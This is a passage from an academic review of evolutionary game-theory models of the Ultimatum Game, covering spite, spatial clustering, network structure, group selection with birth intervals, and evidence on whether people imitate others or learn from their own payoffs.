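Suppose an agent with the number *x* meets one with a higher number *y*, and each proposes once. The lower agent accepts *y* but the higher one refuses *x*, so the higher agent earns 1 − *y* in total and the lower one earns *y*. The higher agent earns more only if *y* is below one half. For example, an agent with 0.55 earns less than any lower agent it meets, even one that offers only 0.05.

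This result depends on the refusal, which costs the higher agent *x* but costs the lower one 1 − *x*, a larger amount whenever *x* is below one half. If the higher agent accepted *x*, it would earn 1 − *y* + *x* in total and the lower agent would earn 1 − *x* + *y*, so the stingier agent would always earn more.

A type that does better in a single encounter does not necessarily spread, because agents with the same number accept each other's offers. Whichever type is rare earns less than the common one, as in Rand and colleagues' two-strategy example, so any uniform population resists single newcomers.

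Offers can still rise if the population always contains several numbers. If the agents' numbers are spread evenly over a range of width *b*, the highest number earns the most as long as it is below (1 − *b*)/2. Selection then moves the whole range upward until it is close to one half. With a width of 0.02, for example, the highest number earns the most until it reaches 0.49. But if the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best number is only one third. Small errors, as in Page and Nowak's simulation, therefore bring offers closer to an equal split than a wide variety of strategies would.

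### What could justify the tie?

In a well-mixed population, an agent that could set its threshold separately from its offer would gain a lot by doing so. Suppose the agents' numbers are spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.45. Agents refuse half of the offers, so on average they earn 0.5 from two games, one as proposer and one as responder. An agent that offers 0.45 and accepts everything earns 0.95 on average, 0.55 as proposer and 0.40 as responder. Imitation would quickly spread this strategy if the model allowed it. The high thresholds therefore depend largely on the assumption that *p* equals *q*, which needs a justification from outside the game.

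One possible justification for tying thresholds to offers is that people see each other's offers but rarely their thresholds. Someone who copies a generous proposer may have to guess the lowest offer that person would accept, and may guess that it is about the same as what the person offers. The tie would then be a side effect of how people learn. However, learners who remember their own earnings as responders could still find out that accepting more offers earns them more.

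The tie between an agent's offer and its acceptance threshold might also evolve. In *Empathy Emerges Spontaneously in the Ultimatum Game*, Iranzo, Floría and colleagues (2012) found that agents with equal offers and thresholds displaced agents whose offers and thresholds were independent. Their simulations used small groups and networks, so this result does not justify assuming the tie when any agent can meet any other.

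An exact tie between what people offer and the least they would accept is too strict to describe real behaviour, because on average people offer more than that minimum. A weaker version would require only that people who demand more also offer more. In *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) compared people's rejections with their behaviour in the dictator game in two large experiments. Some of the people who rejected low offers shared fairly as dictators, but others behaved spitefully, so high thresholds do not always go with generosity. This is only indirect evidence about offers in the Ultimatum Game, since a person who gives nothing as a dictator may still offer half to avoid a rejection.

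### Refusals that hurt rivals

Refusing an offer of 10 percent costs the responder 0.1 of the sum and the proposer 0.9. In a large population with random pairing, this doesn't help the responder, because the proposer is only one of many rivals, but in a small group it can. With ten members, the proposer's loss of 0.9 lowers the average earnings of the other nine by 0.1, the same amount the responder gives up. With fewer than ten, the responder gains relative to the average of the others. Nowak and colleagues mention the general rule that in a group of *N* members a responder should refuse only offers below 1/*N* of the sum.

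Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, study a more general version of this effect, in which agents meet unlike types more often than they would by chance. Proposers offer either half or a smaller amount *l*, and responders either accept both offers or refuse the smaller one. These choices give the stingy, lenient and fair strategies from before, plus a spiteful one that makes the low offer but refuses it from others. With probability *m*, an agent meets someone with a different strategy, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The shares of the four strategies change according to the replicator equation.

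With random pairing, spiteful agents disappear. Suppose the low offer *l* is 0.1 and a few spiteful agents enter a stingy population. In a pair of games with a stingy agent, a spiteful agent earns 0.9, because its own low offer is accepted and it rejects the one it receives. Two stingy agents earn 1 each, so the spiteful agent does worse. But a stingy agent earns only 0.1 against a spiteful one. If stingy agents meet spiteful partners with probability *m*, they average 1 − 0.9*m*, which falls below the spiteful agent's 0.9 once *m* exceeds 1/9. For other low offers, the threshold for *m* is *l*/(1 − *l*).

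When a responder refuses half of the sum, both players lose the same amount, so the responder gains no relative advantage. Spiteful agents therefore gain nothing by refusing generous offers, and lenient agents can survive alongside spiteful ones.

Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations from random starting populations for each value of *m*, with a low offer of 0.1. The first three result columns show shares of runs without mutation. The last two columns show the average share of high offers at the end, first without mutation and then with a mutation rate of 0.001.

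| *m* | All stingy | Fair and lenient | Spiteful and lenient | High offers | High offers with mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% | 27% |

High offers are most common just above the limit of 1/9. As encounters between unlike agents become more frequent than that, spiteful agents become more common and lenient ones less common. With mutation, the mixtures of fair and lenient agents no longer last, for the same reason as in the earlier models. Only the mixture with spiteful agents preserves a substantial share of high offers. Meeting similar agents more often than chance helps cooperation in many other games, but it makes almost no difference here because stingy agents do as well with each other as fair agents do.

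The high offers and high thresholds in these mixtures belong to different agents. Lenient agents offer half and accept anything, while spiteful agents offer 10 percent and refuse offers that low. At *m* = 0.15, Forber and Smead's formula gives 54 percent spiteful agents, which implies that responders refuse about a quarter of all offers. The average offer is about 0.28, and the average threshold is 0.27 or 0.32, depending on whether one counts a lenient agent's threshold as 0 or 0.1. People, by contrast, offer clearly more than the minimum they accept. Forber and Smead also distinguish these refusals from punishment, because low offers are so common in the mixture that making one violates no norm.

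So many encounters between agents with different strategies are harder to explain. Forber and Smead keep *m* constant even when almost all agents have the same strategy, which they call an idealisation. If 1 percent of the population is spiteful and *m* is 0.15, a stingy agent meets a spiteful one in about 16 percent of its games. Each spiteful agent would have to play about 16 games for every game a stingy agent plays. If all agents play equally often, a few spiteful agents cannot meet nearly that many partners, so the model makes it too easy for spite to spread when it is rare in a large population.

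The problem does not arise in small groups. Since agents do not play against themselves, even random pairing makes *m* equal to 1/(*N* − 1) in a population of *N*. This exceeds 1/9 only in populations of fewer than ten, which matches the rule that Nowak and colleagues mention. Forber and Smead suggest that early humans' small groups and encounters with outsiders could have had such effects. However, most of the simulations discussed so far have 100 agents or more, and at that size a responder would gain only by refusing offers of about 1 percent or less.

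### Prejudice between types

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, look for spite when agents meet at random, so that unlike agents don't meet especially often. Their agents have the same four combinations of offer and threshold, and are either unprejudiced, treating everyone alike, or prejudiced. A prejudiced agent favours other prejudiced agents by raising a low offer and reducing a high threshold by an amount *e*. Towards unprejudiced agents, it reduces a high offer by *e* and becomes more demanding.

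Patra and colleagues mainly measure the share of agents with a low basic offer and a high basic threshold, whom they call spiteful. With amounts of 0.1 and 0.5, this share rises suddenly when *e* reaches 0.2. In populations of 100 under strong selection, it reaches about one half. Stingy agents make up most of the rest, and fair agents do not become more common.

The jump occurs because prejudiced spiteful agents begin to accept each other's offers at this point. At *e* = 0.15, they offer each other 0.25 and demand 0.35, so they earn nothing when paired. At *e* = 0.25, they offer 0.35 and demand 0.25. They also accept offers from prejudiced stingy agents, who raise theirs to 0.35 as well, so the two types earn the same when paired with each other. Under these conditions, nearly the whole population is prejudiced. High basic thresholds are then common because they rarely lead to a refusal,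 so their frequency is weak evidence that refusing low offers pays.

The sudden rise disappeared when Patra and colleagues tried agents that are hostile to unprejudiced agents but do not favour their own kind. This fits the explanation that spiteful agents need the better terms they give each other.

### Refusals that save a resource

In Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026), *Stochastic ultimatum game*, refusal has a different benefit, which is that a depleted resource can recover. The proposer owns a resource that can renew itself, such as a stock of food, and repeatedly negotiates with the same responder over how to divide what they take from it. They use up part of the resource when they agree and take nothing when the responder refuses. Proposers and responders belong to separate populations, and each agent bases its next choice on the other's last choice and on whether the resource is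 plentiful or depleted.

Patra and colleagues measure how often a high demand meets a high offer, which they call fairness, and how often it meets a low offer, which they call spite. When the resource recovers quickly, fairness is common and spite is rare. When it recovers slowly, many pairs refuse to agree while the resource is depleted. In one common pattern, the refusal restores the resource, the pair then divides it equally, and the division depletes it again. Demands are high in both states, but offers are high only when the resource is plentiful.

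Such refusals can benefit both sides. Suppose a plentiful resource yields 1 per round and a depleted one yields *n*, and the pair divides everything equally. If the responder refuses every second round, each player earns ½ every two rounds, or ¼ per round. If the responder always accepts, each earns *n*/2 per round once the resource is depleted. Refusing is therefore better for both if *n* is below ½. It is then closer to saving than to spite, and it helps the responder only because the same two players meet again, which is unlikely when players are paired at random in a large population.

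## Playing and copying within neighbourhoods and groups

Refusing a low offer can benefit the responder in a small group because it hurts one of their few rivals. The same can happen in a large population if agents play with a few neighbours and copy only those neighbours.

Copying neighbours also creates clusters of agents with similar strategies. Agents in a cluster play mostly with each other, and if their offers meet each other's thresholds, they accept all of them. Only agents at the edge meet others whose strategies do not fit theirs.

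### Clusters on rings and grids

Page, Nowak and Sigmund (2000), in *The spatial ultimatum game*, found that selection leads to tiny offers in a well-mixed population but to much fairer ones when agents have fixed positions. In the simplest arrangement, the agents form a ring, and each plays both roles with each of its two neighbours. The agent at each position is then replaced by a copy of itself or of one of those neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to earnings. Small random errors alter the copied offer and threshold.

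Suppose the agents on one part of the ring play (0.1, 0.1) and those on the next part play (0.4, 0.4). Away from the border, every agent earns 1 from each neighbour, or 2 in total. At the border, the stingy agent accepts 0.4, but the generous agent refuses 0.1. The generous agent earns 0.6 from their two games and 1.6 in total, while the stingy one earns 0.4 and 1.4 in total. The generous strategy takes over the stingy border position with probability 1.6/5, or 32 percent, and the stingy strategy takes over the generous one with probability 1.4/5, or 28 percent. The generous cluster therefore grows on average.

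In a well-mixed population, the generous agents would earn more than the stingy ones only if they made up more than 40 percent of the total. On the ring, their overall share doesn't matter, because agents at the border compete only with their neighbours.

Refusing low offers is essential to the spread of the generous strategy. If the generous border agent accepted 0.1, it would earn 1.7 instead of 1.6, but its stingy neighbour would earn 2.3 instead of 1.4. The generous strategy would then have only a 28 percent chance of taking over the neighbour's position and a 38 percent chance of losing its own. Lenient agents, which undermine generous norms in well-mixed populations, therefore lose ground wherever they border stingy ones, though not inside a generous cluster.

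The edge of a long cluster advances in this way for any common offer below one half, but small clusters need lower offers to spread. *Evolutionary dynamics of the ultimatum game* (Wedgwood, 2010), a thesis that Page supervised, gives the limits from the original paper. Two newcomers side by side on a ring are expected to spread if they offer at most 0.43. On a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, the limit for a block of three by three agents is 0.342. A straight edge on the grid would still advance with offers up to one half, but each corner agent of the block faces two outsiders and earns less than the others.

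Wedgwood also reran the simulations. The table shows average offers and thresholds late in these runs. Its first row gives the results for a well-mixed population of 100 agents with small copying errors.

| Arrangement | Neighbours | Mean offer | Mean threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | everyone | 0.08–0.11 | 0.05–0.07 |
| Ring of 100 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Ring of 100 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
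| Ring of 100 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grid, 10 × 10 | 4 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Grid, 50 × 50 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Grid, 100 × 100 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The result for the largest grid is close to the limit of 0.342. Iranzo and colleagues summarise the original results as offers of about 34 percent on both the ring and the grid. Wedgwood obtained 42 percent on the ring with two neighbours, but describes this as consistent with the original paper. Wedgwood's figures for rings with more neighbours may be too low, since Page and colleagues followed their populations ten times longer and Wedgwood suspects that offers were still rising.

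Offers exceed thresholds by only 0.02 or 0.03 in all the ring and grid simulations. Neighbourhoods therefore explain why offers and thresholds are both high, but the gap they produce is much smaller than the gap between people's offers and thresholds.

### How the copying rule changes the outcome

The ring example depends on a particular way of copying. Iranzo and colleagues tested other ways on a grid of 40 by 40 agents with four neighbours each. Agents either copied the neighbour that had earned most or used proportional imitation, in which an agent may copy a random neighbour if it has earned more. They either played each neighbour once in each role or took random roles, and they copied either exactly or with errors of at most 0.001. Each table cell gives the average offer, then the average threshold.

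| Copying rule | Roles | Exact copies | Copies with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best neighbour | One of each | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.02 / 0.01 |
| Best neighbour | Random | 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Proportional | One of each | 0.40 / 0.37 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| Proportional | Random | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.36 |

In six of the eight versions, the population settles on an offer between 0.34 and 0.41 and a threshold just below it. The two exceptions are the versions in which agents always copy the best neighbour and their earnings do not depend on luck.

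If agents copy exactly, different strategies then survive side by side. An agent inside a cluster earns 4 from its four neighbours if the cluster's members accept each other's offers, whatever the amount. An agent at the edge earns less, but it has a neighbour with the same strategy that earns 4, so it copies that neighbour rather than one outside the cluster. Clusters therefore stop growing and shrinking early in the run, and the average in the table includes many strategies that never competed with each other.

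With copying errors, the same rule eventually brings offers and thresholds close to zero. They first settle well above zero, but errors keep producing agents that accept slightly less than their neighbours. Such an agent completes more deals and earns more, so its neighbours copy it. Thresholds fall in tiny steps, and offers follow. Random roles and proportional imitation disrupt this process because the advantage of a slightly lower threshold is too small to stand out from random variation.

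Iranzo and colleagues conclude that high offers survive in the other versions because evolution practically stops. Early competition between very different strategies favours offers and thresholds between a quarter and a half, and afterwards imitation is too imprecise for small advantages to spread. To explain the early stage, they calculate which strategy is most likely to beat a single neighbour whose offer and threshold are random numbers below one half, and find that it offers and demands half. If they leave out strategies that typically complete only one of the two deals with a neighbour, the calculated offer and threshold fall to a quarter. The calculation covers only one opponent at a time, but the simulated offers fall between these two values.

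The gap between offers and thresholds was much wider on small grids. With 100 agents and proportional imitation, offers averaged about 0.3 and thresholds about 0.22. In some of these runs, thresholds fell close to zero while offers stayed high. According to Iranzo and colleagues, a small starting population may contain no agent whose offer and threshold are both near 0.25. When they added a few such agents at the start, the usual narrow gap returned. The wider gap in small populations is therefore partly due to chance in which strategies were available to copy.

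### Coarse and fine strategies

Szolnoki and colleagues examined how finely agents need to distinguish between strategies. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, separately for offers and thresholds. An agent that imitates a neighbour draws its new offer and threshold at random from the intervals that contain the neighbour's. With five intervals, for example, an agent copying an offer of 0.25 may offer anything between 0.2 and 0.4. The agents sit on a grid and use the Fermi rule with strong selection.

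With five intervals, two strategies survive and share the grid almost equally. Both have thresholds below 0.2, but one offers less than 0.2 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. With more intervals, a single strategy takes over, and the winning strategy is more generous when the intervals are narrower. The table lists the most common winners.

| Intervals | Winning offers | Winning thresholds |
|---|---|---|
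| 11 | 0.27–0.36 | 0.18–0.27 |
| 21 | 0.38–0.43 | 0.33–0.38 |
| 41 | 0.44–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| 161 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.47 |

In each case, the winning offer lies one interval above the winning threshold. If offers and thresholds came from the same interval, two agents with the same strategy would refuse about half of each other's offers. An offer one interval higher prevents all these refusals, and with narrower intervals it needs to exceed the threshold by less.

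The number of available strategies seems to matter more than mistakes in copying them. Szolnoki and colleagues present the result as an effect of accurate imitation, but they obtained the same main results when every agent played the midpoint of its intervals, so that copying introduced no errors. In many experiments people choose among tenths of the sum, which is about as coarse as the version with 11 intervals. The winning offers in that version are only around 0.3.

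### Networks with different numbers of neighbours

When agents on a ring have more neighbours, each agent plays with a larger part of the population, and its neighbours are more likely to be neighbours of each other. Kuperman and Risau Gusman (2007) separated these effects in *The effect of the topology on the spatial ultimatum game* by comparing rings with random networks in which every agent has the same number of neighbours. They used 1,000 to 10,000 agents and the update rule of Page and colleagues.

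Offers fell as the number of neighbours grew, and for a given number of neighbours they were higher on the ring than with random links. When Kuperman and Risau Gusman gradually replaced the ring's links with random ones, the share of an agent's neighbours that were also neighbours of each other fell, and offers fell almost linearly with it. Wedgwood found that agents with four neighbours each offered 0.29 on the ring but only 0.10 with random links.

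To see why, suppose two generous newcomers are neighbours, offer 0.3 and refuse the tiny offers of everyone else. If every player has four neighbours, each newcomer earns 1 from the other and 0.7 from each of three outsiders, 3.1 in total. An outsider next to one newcomer earns 3.3, because it gets 0.3 from the newcomer and 1 from each of its other three neighbours. An outsider next to both earns only 2.6. On the ring, two outsiders are next to both newcomers and earn less than the newcomers do. In a large random network, usually no outsider is next to both, so every outsider the newcomers play with earns more than the newcomers.

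However, shared neighbours are not always necessary. On a square grid, no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other, yet offers reach about a third of the sum. Szolnoki and colleagues found the same main results after replacing a tenth of the grid's links with random ones.

In real social networks, some people have many more contacts than others. *The Ultimatum Game in Complex Networks* (Sinatra, Iranzo and colleagues, 2008) compares two kinds of network, each with 10,000 agents who have four neighbours on average. In one, the number of neighbours varies moderately from agent to agent. The other is a scale-free network, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few, called hubs, have very many. The agents use proportional imitation and compare total earnings.

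Sinatra and colleagues first set each agent's threshold equal to its offer. In the network without hubs, most offers ended up close to one half, as they do in a well-mixed population of such agents. With hubs, offers varied more widely, and some above one half survived. Suppose everyone offers about half except a hub with 40 neighbours, which offers 0.8. The hub refuses its neighbours' offers but keeps 0.2 from each of its own, so it earns 8, while a neighbour with four other contacts earns 4.8. A hub that offers less than half can also do well. Its neighbours refuse its offers, but it still receives half from each of them, so with nine or more neighbours it earns at least as much as they do.

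The neighbours then copy the hub's strategy, although the hub succeeds because of its position. If agents compared average earnings per contact instead, the generous hub would have 0.2 and its neighbour 0.96, so the neighbour would have no reason to copy the hub. Whether hubs spread generosity or stinginess in this model depends largely on which strategy they happen to have.

For agents with independent offers and thresholds, Iranzo and colleagues report that the averages in these networks resemble those on their own grid under proportional imitation, though with a somewhat wider gap. They also note that Kuperman and Risau Gusman found much lower offers, and suggest that random links destroy the clusters. Random links can't be the whole explanation, because Sinatra and colleagues' networks have them too. A more likely reason is that Sinatra and colleagues describe no copying errors. Once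 very low offers have disappeared, nothing in their model brings them back, whereas the errors in Kuperman and Risau Gusman's model let thresholds keep falling.

*Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing* tests part of this in an experiment where people played both roles at once with fixed partners in a network. Offers were fairer than in groups without a fixed structure, as the models predict. But participants kept their thresholds low throughout and adjusted their offers to what those around them would accept. In the simulations on grids and rings, thresholds stay high because players copy neighbours who earn more, which these participants did not do.

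### Groups that grow and split

Schank and Miller return to random pairing but confine it to groups. Their population of up to 10,000 agents starts with 200 to 1,000 groups, each placed at random on a large grid. In every time step, each agent plays one game in a random role with a random member of its group. The sum varies around an average of 10 units, and offers and thresholds are multiples of a tenth.

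A group splits in two when it reaches its maximum size, which is between 20 and 100 in most runs. Each member has an even chance of moving to the new group. The new group usually settles next to the old one, but one time in ten it goes to a random place. When only one member of a group is left, it joins the nearest group. About one newborn in ten moves to a neighbouring group.

Agents inherit their strategies rather than imitating others. A child gets either its offer or its threshold from its parent and the other from a random member of the parent's group. Each value has a 1 percent chance of mutating. To have a child, an agent must have saved 5*m* units and waited at least *m* time steps since its own birth or its last child. The average agent earns exactly 5*m* units in *m* games if nobody refuses an offer. If each game stands for about a week, *m* = 150 corresponds to the three years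 that typically separate births in populations without birth control.

An agent lives for about four such intervals. Its children survive only if the population is below its maximum, so groups that reproduce faster gradually replace slower ones.

Schank and Miller ran this model with and without the minimum interval, and with and without groups. Each run lasted 1,000 generations. Offers and thresholds started at random, except in the second row.

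| Population | Minimum interval | Mean offer | Offer-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | With or without | about 0.2 | about 0.09 |
| Well-mixed, all starting at zero | With or without | about 0.1 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Groups | Without | about 0.3 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Groups | With | about 0.4 or more | 0.16–0.2 |

In well-mixed populations, the interval makes almost no difference. From a random start, offers evolve to 0.2, one step above the smallest positive offer. A proposer who switches from 0.2 to 0.1 keeps 0.9 instead of 0.8, but gains nothing if more than one responder in nine refuses 0.1. As long as some responders refuse 0.1, the population can stay at 0.2 for a long time, though one run without the interval later fell to 0.1.

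Only the version with groups and birth intervals produced both offers and a gap as large as those of people, which average 0.415 and 0.144. Some runs in which all agents started at zero also reached offers of 0.4, so groups can raise a stingy population's offers as well as preserve generous ones. With the largest groups, however, several runs stayed near 0.3 and one stayed at 0.2.

### The costs of offering and of refusing

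Schank and Miller explain these results by comparing the offer cost, which is what a proposer gives away, with the rejection cost, which is what both players lose when they fail to agree. In a well-mixed population, an agent that makes the smallest acceptable offer keeps both costs low. A minimum birth interval makes offer costs less important.

Suppose *m* is 150, so a child requires 750 units, and everybody in a group offers 0.4. Each agent earns an average of 5 units per game and has 750 after 150 games. If one agent offers 0.2 and everyone accepts, it earns an average of 6 per game and has 750 after 125. Without a minimum interval, it could have children 20 percent faster than the others. With the interval, it keeps the extra savings but still has to wait until step 150, and it can never have children more often than once every 150 steps.

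This lowers the other members' earnings. In a group of ten, the other nine now earn about 4.9 units per game and need 153 games instead of 150, so the group as a whole has fewer children.

Refusals do more damage because they destroy resources instead of moving them from one member to another. If one member of a group of ten refuses every offer, the group loses a tenth of its income. When the others offer 0.4, that member loses 40 percent of its own income and each of the others loses almost 7 percent. Groups with fewer refusals have more children, split more often and survive longer. Schank and Miller describe a wide gap between offers and thresholds as insurance, since a newcomer who insists on 0.3 will accept a group's offers of 0.4 but refuse offers of 0.2.

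High offers also make an agent's earnings depend less on which role it gets. Where everybody offers 0.1, an agent earns 9 units as proposer and 1 as responder. Where everybody offers 0.4, it earns 6 or 4. Bad luck in the roles can delay an agent's next birth, but good luck can't make it come sooner than the minimum interval, so groups with more equal divisions should lose fewer births to chance. Schank and Miller mention this luck mainly for short intervals, when an agent has few games to make up for a bad start.

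This account explains high offers and a wide gap better than it explains positive thresholds. Lower thresholds would also prevent refusals, without reducing anyone's payoff. Thresholds probably stay positive because refusals are rare in groups that offer 0.4, so members with high thresholds do little harm until low offers appear. As in the well-mixed models, mutation would then produce high thresholds faster than selection removes them.

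Raising the mutation rate from 1 to 10 percent, however, lowered offers in groups, especially large ones, although it raised them by about 0.07 in well-mixed populations. The high offers in groups therefore do not depend on a constant supply of generous mutants. The higher rate also made responders refuse more than 27 percent of offers of half or more, compared with 2.5 percent at the lower rate.

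Close kinship does not seem to be necessary either. Schank and Miller increased the share of newborns that leave their group from 10 to 50 percent, which should make members less closely related, and offers hardly changed. Neither the density of groups nor inheritance from a single parent made much difference.

The rejection rate was generally lower than in experiments. Schank and Miller measured it by pairing agents from the whole population, usually from different groups, so it reflects differences between groups as well as within them. Tripling the population while keeping the same maximum group size raised the rejection rate by 43 percent, presumably because there were more groups with different norms. Offers and thresholds changed by only about 2 percent.

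### Surpluses, shortages and unpaired agents

In the main simulations, the average agent has saved enough for a child exactly when the interval ends. Schank and Miller varied the required savings by up to 10 percent in either direction to see how much this timing matters.

If a child requires 10 percent more units, an agent that earns 5 units per game needs 165 games instead of 150. An agent that earns 5.5 by making lower offers needs only 150, so lower offers again lead to faster births. Offers and gaps therefore fell. With intervals of 200 steps or more and shortages of at least 8 percent, they came close to their levels in groups without a minimum interval.

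If a child requires 5 percent less income, a group can lose 5 percent of its income to refusals without delaying births. Low offers are then less risky, and they usually became more common in groups with a maximum size above 20. In the largest groups, when intervals were long and the surplus was 4 percent or more, offers often fell to the level of well-mixed populations.

The smallest groups reacted differently. With intervals of 400 or 500 steps, most surpluses raised offers above one half, in one case to 0.87. Schank and Miller suggest as a possible explanation that a single demanding member does so much harm in a group of about nine that very high offers are a worthwhile safeguard. With intervals of 25 or 50 steps, offers stayed about the same whatever the surplus.

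The close match between income and required savings therefore matters for most intervals. A surplus or shortage of 1 percent changed little, but one of several percent often changed a great deal. Schank and Miller argue that natural selection would keep income and required savings in balance by adjusting the birth interval to the available resources. This is reasonable, but their model fixes the interval, so the simulations do not show that such a balance would arise.

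The rule for handling an unpaired agent seems minor but has a similar effect. When a group has an odd number of members, one agent has no partner. In the main simulations, this agent plays with a member who has already had a game, and only the unpaired agent keeps its share. Schank and Miller also tried letting both keep their shares, leaving the unpaired agent without a game, and giving it the whole sum half the time and nothing otherwise.

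These rules changed offers and thresholds considerably in groups of at most 20, but much less in larger groups. In a group with an odd number of members, letting both players keep their shares raises the group's income, and leaving one agent out lowers it by the same amount. The change is 11 percent in a group of nine, but only 2 percent in a group of 49. Giving the unpaired agent everything or nothing leaves average income unchanged when nobody refuses offers, but that agent's earnings no longer depend on its strategy. With the shortest intervals, all the rules led to the same results.

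### What imitation would have to look like

Schank and Miller suggest that social learning could spread the same norms faster than inheritance does, but point out that the usual imitation rules do not fit their model. In the example with an interval of 150 steps, the agent that offers 0.2 earns more than everyone else, so under the Fermi rule the others would tend to copy it. The interval would no longer protect generous offers, because extra income would make an agent more likely to be copied even if it did not lead to more children.

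For imitation to have the same effect as inheritance, agents would have to measure success in a way that levels off as wealth grows. For instance, they could copy members who have more children, or those who have enough to live on, ignoring any wealth beyond that. Chen and colleagues' agents instead give more weight to richer agents, no matter how much those agents have already saved.

Groups would also have to influence each other. In the present model, a group with few refusals spreads by having more children and splitting. If agents copied only members of their own group and no groups grew or split, a norm that served its group well would not spread to others. Agents would have to copy the offers and thresholds of successful neighbouring groups, or move into those groups and adopt them there. Schank and Miller leave designing such a rule to future work.

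## Whether people copy others or learn from their own results

Nearly all the models so far assume that strategies spread because agents copy successful agents or descend from them. Participants in most Ultimatum Game experiments can't copy others because they see only the results of their own games. They can still learn by repeating offers that worked and dropping those that failed, but this doesn't always lead to the same offers as copying.

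### Watching other players

In *Does observation of others affect learning in strategic environments?*, Duffy and Feltovich (1999) tested what happens when players can see how others play. They had 72 students play 40 rounds in pairs, with each pair dividing 10 dollars in whole dollars. Students kept the same role throughout and met a random partner each round. In three sessions they saw only their own results, while in three others they also saw the offer, answer and earnings of one other randomly chosen pair after every round.

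| Rounds | Mean offer, own results only | Mean offer, with observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 39% | 42% |
| 16–20 | 37% | 43% |
| 36–40 | 36% | 47% |
| All 40 | 37% | 44% |

In the last ten rounds, every session with observation had a higher mean offer than every session without it. There were only three sessions of each kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The proposers' reactions suggest that they were not mainly copying whoever earned more. Some had just earned 6 dollars from an offer of 40 percent when they saw how another proposer's 40 percent offer turned out. In the next round, they offered 40 percent or less 82 percent of the time if they had seen that offer accepted, but only 42 percent of the time if they had seen it refused. Under the usual imitation rules, the other proposer's result should not have affected them, because that proposer made the same offer and earned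 no more than they did.

Proposers who had offered half and earned 5 dollars provide a better test of copying. They lowered their offer to 40 percent or less in 58 percent of cases after seeing someone else earn 6 dollars by offering 40 percent, and in 51 percent of cases after seeing a responder refuse that offer. Proposers thus seem to have watched other games mainly to learn what responders would accept. As a check, Duffy and Feltovich randomly matched proposers in the other sessions with games those proposers had not seen, and found no similar pattern.

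Responders who could observe others seem to have become less willing over time to accept low offers, compared with responders who could not. Copying success should have made them more willing, because they could see others accept low offers and earn money. The difference appears in an analysis of individual answers, which are not independent of each other, but it is not significant in the session averages. If the change was real, it may also have contributed to the rise in offers.

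### Imitation in the prisoner's dilemma

More direct evidence of imitation comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had people play this game in a spatial arrangement under two treatments. If players imitate success, they should switch from cooperation to defection differently in the two treatments.

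Cooperation and earnings did not differ significantly between the treatments. However, when participants faced a more successful co-player, their switching depended on the difference in earnings, which Grujić and Lenaerts interpret as imitation. But a player who defects against a cooperator earns more than the cooperator, so a cooperator who then defects may be either copying or retaliating.

Other experiments have had mixed results. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Traulsen and colleagues in which imitation could account for about 62 percent of choices. It also cites a comparison of prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people often responded to what others did rather than to what others earned.

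Even clear evidence that people imitate each other in the prisoner's dilemma would not show that they do so in the Ultimatum Game. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma choose between the same two actions and can see what the other did, but players of the Ultimatum Game rarely see each other's thresholds.

### Repeating what has paid

Agents that learn from their own results need no information about other players' earnings. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, give each agent a number, called a propensity, for every strategy it can play. The agent chooses a strategy with probability

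propensity of the strategy / sum of all its propensities

It then adds its payoff to the propensity of the strategy it has just played and leaves the others unchanged.

In Roth and Erev's version of the Ultimatum Game, the sum is 10, offers and thresholds are whole numbers from 1 to 9, and an agent's propensities initially add up to 10. If a proposer starts with equal propensities and a responder accepts its offer of 4, its chance of offering 4 rises from 11 to 44 percent. A refusal leaves the offer's propensity unchanged, so that offer becomes less likely only when responders accept other offers. Because the sum of the propensities keeps growing, later payoffs change behaviour less than early ones.

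To see why proposers learn faster than responders, suppose proposers offer either 4 or 1, and responders either accept both offers or refuse the offer of 1. Everyone starts with a propensity of 5 for each option. An offer of 4 earns the proposer 6, while an offer of 1 earns 4.5 on average because half of the responders refuse it. A responder earns 2.5 on average by accepting both offers and 2 by refusing the low one. After one round, the chance that a proposer offers 4 rises by an average of 3.5 percentage points, while the chance that a responder accepts both offers rises by only 1.1.

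Responders learn even more slowly as low offers become rarer, as they do in Gale and colleagues' imitating populations. Roth and Erev use the difference in learning speed between proposers and responders to explain why offers remain far above the minimum.

The two models are similar because, once the sum of an agent's propensities is large compared with a single payoff, the average change in its probabilities is approximately the change given by the replicator equation, divided by that sum. An agent that learns alone therefore tends to move in the same direction as an imitating population, but more and more slowly as that sum grows.

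### How well the rule follows real players

Roth and Erev compared their simulations with experiments in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States, where participants played ten rounds against different partners and saw only their own results. At first, the most common offer in all four countries was half. By the tenth round it was still half in Slovenia and the United States, but it had fallen to 40 percent in Israel, and in Japan offers of 40 and 45 percent were the most common.

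The simulated agents started with propensities estimated from the first two rounds in each country. In the Israeli simulations, the most common offer typically fell to 40 percent within about four rounds, while in the Slovenian simulations it usually stayed at half for more than 1,000 rounds. The rule matched real play less well in Japan, where the same drop typically took over 600 simulated rounds but real players moved away from half within ten.

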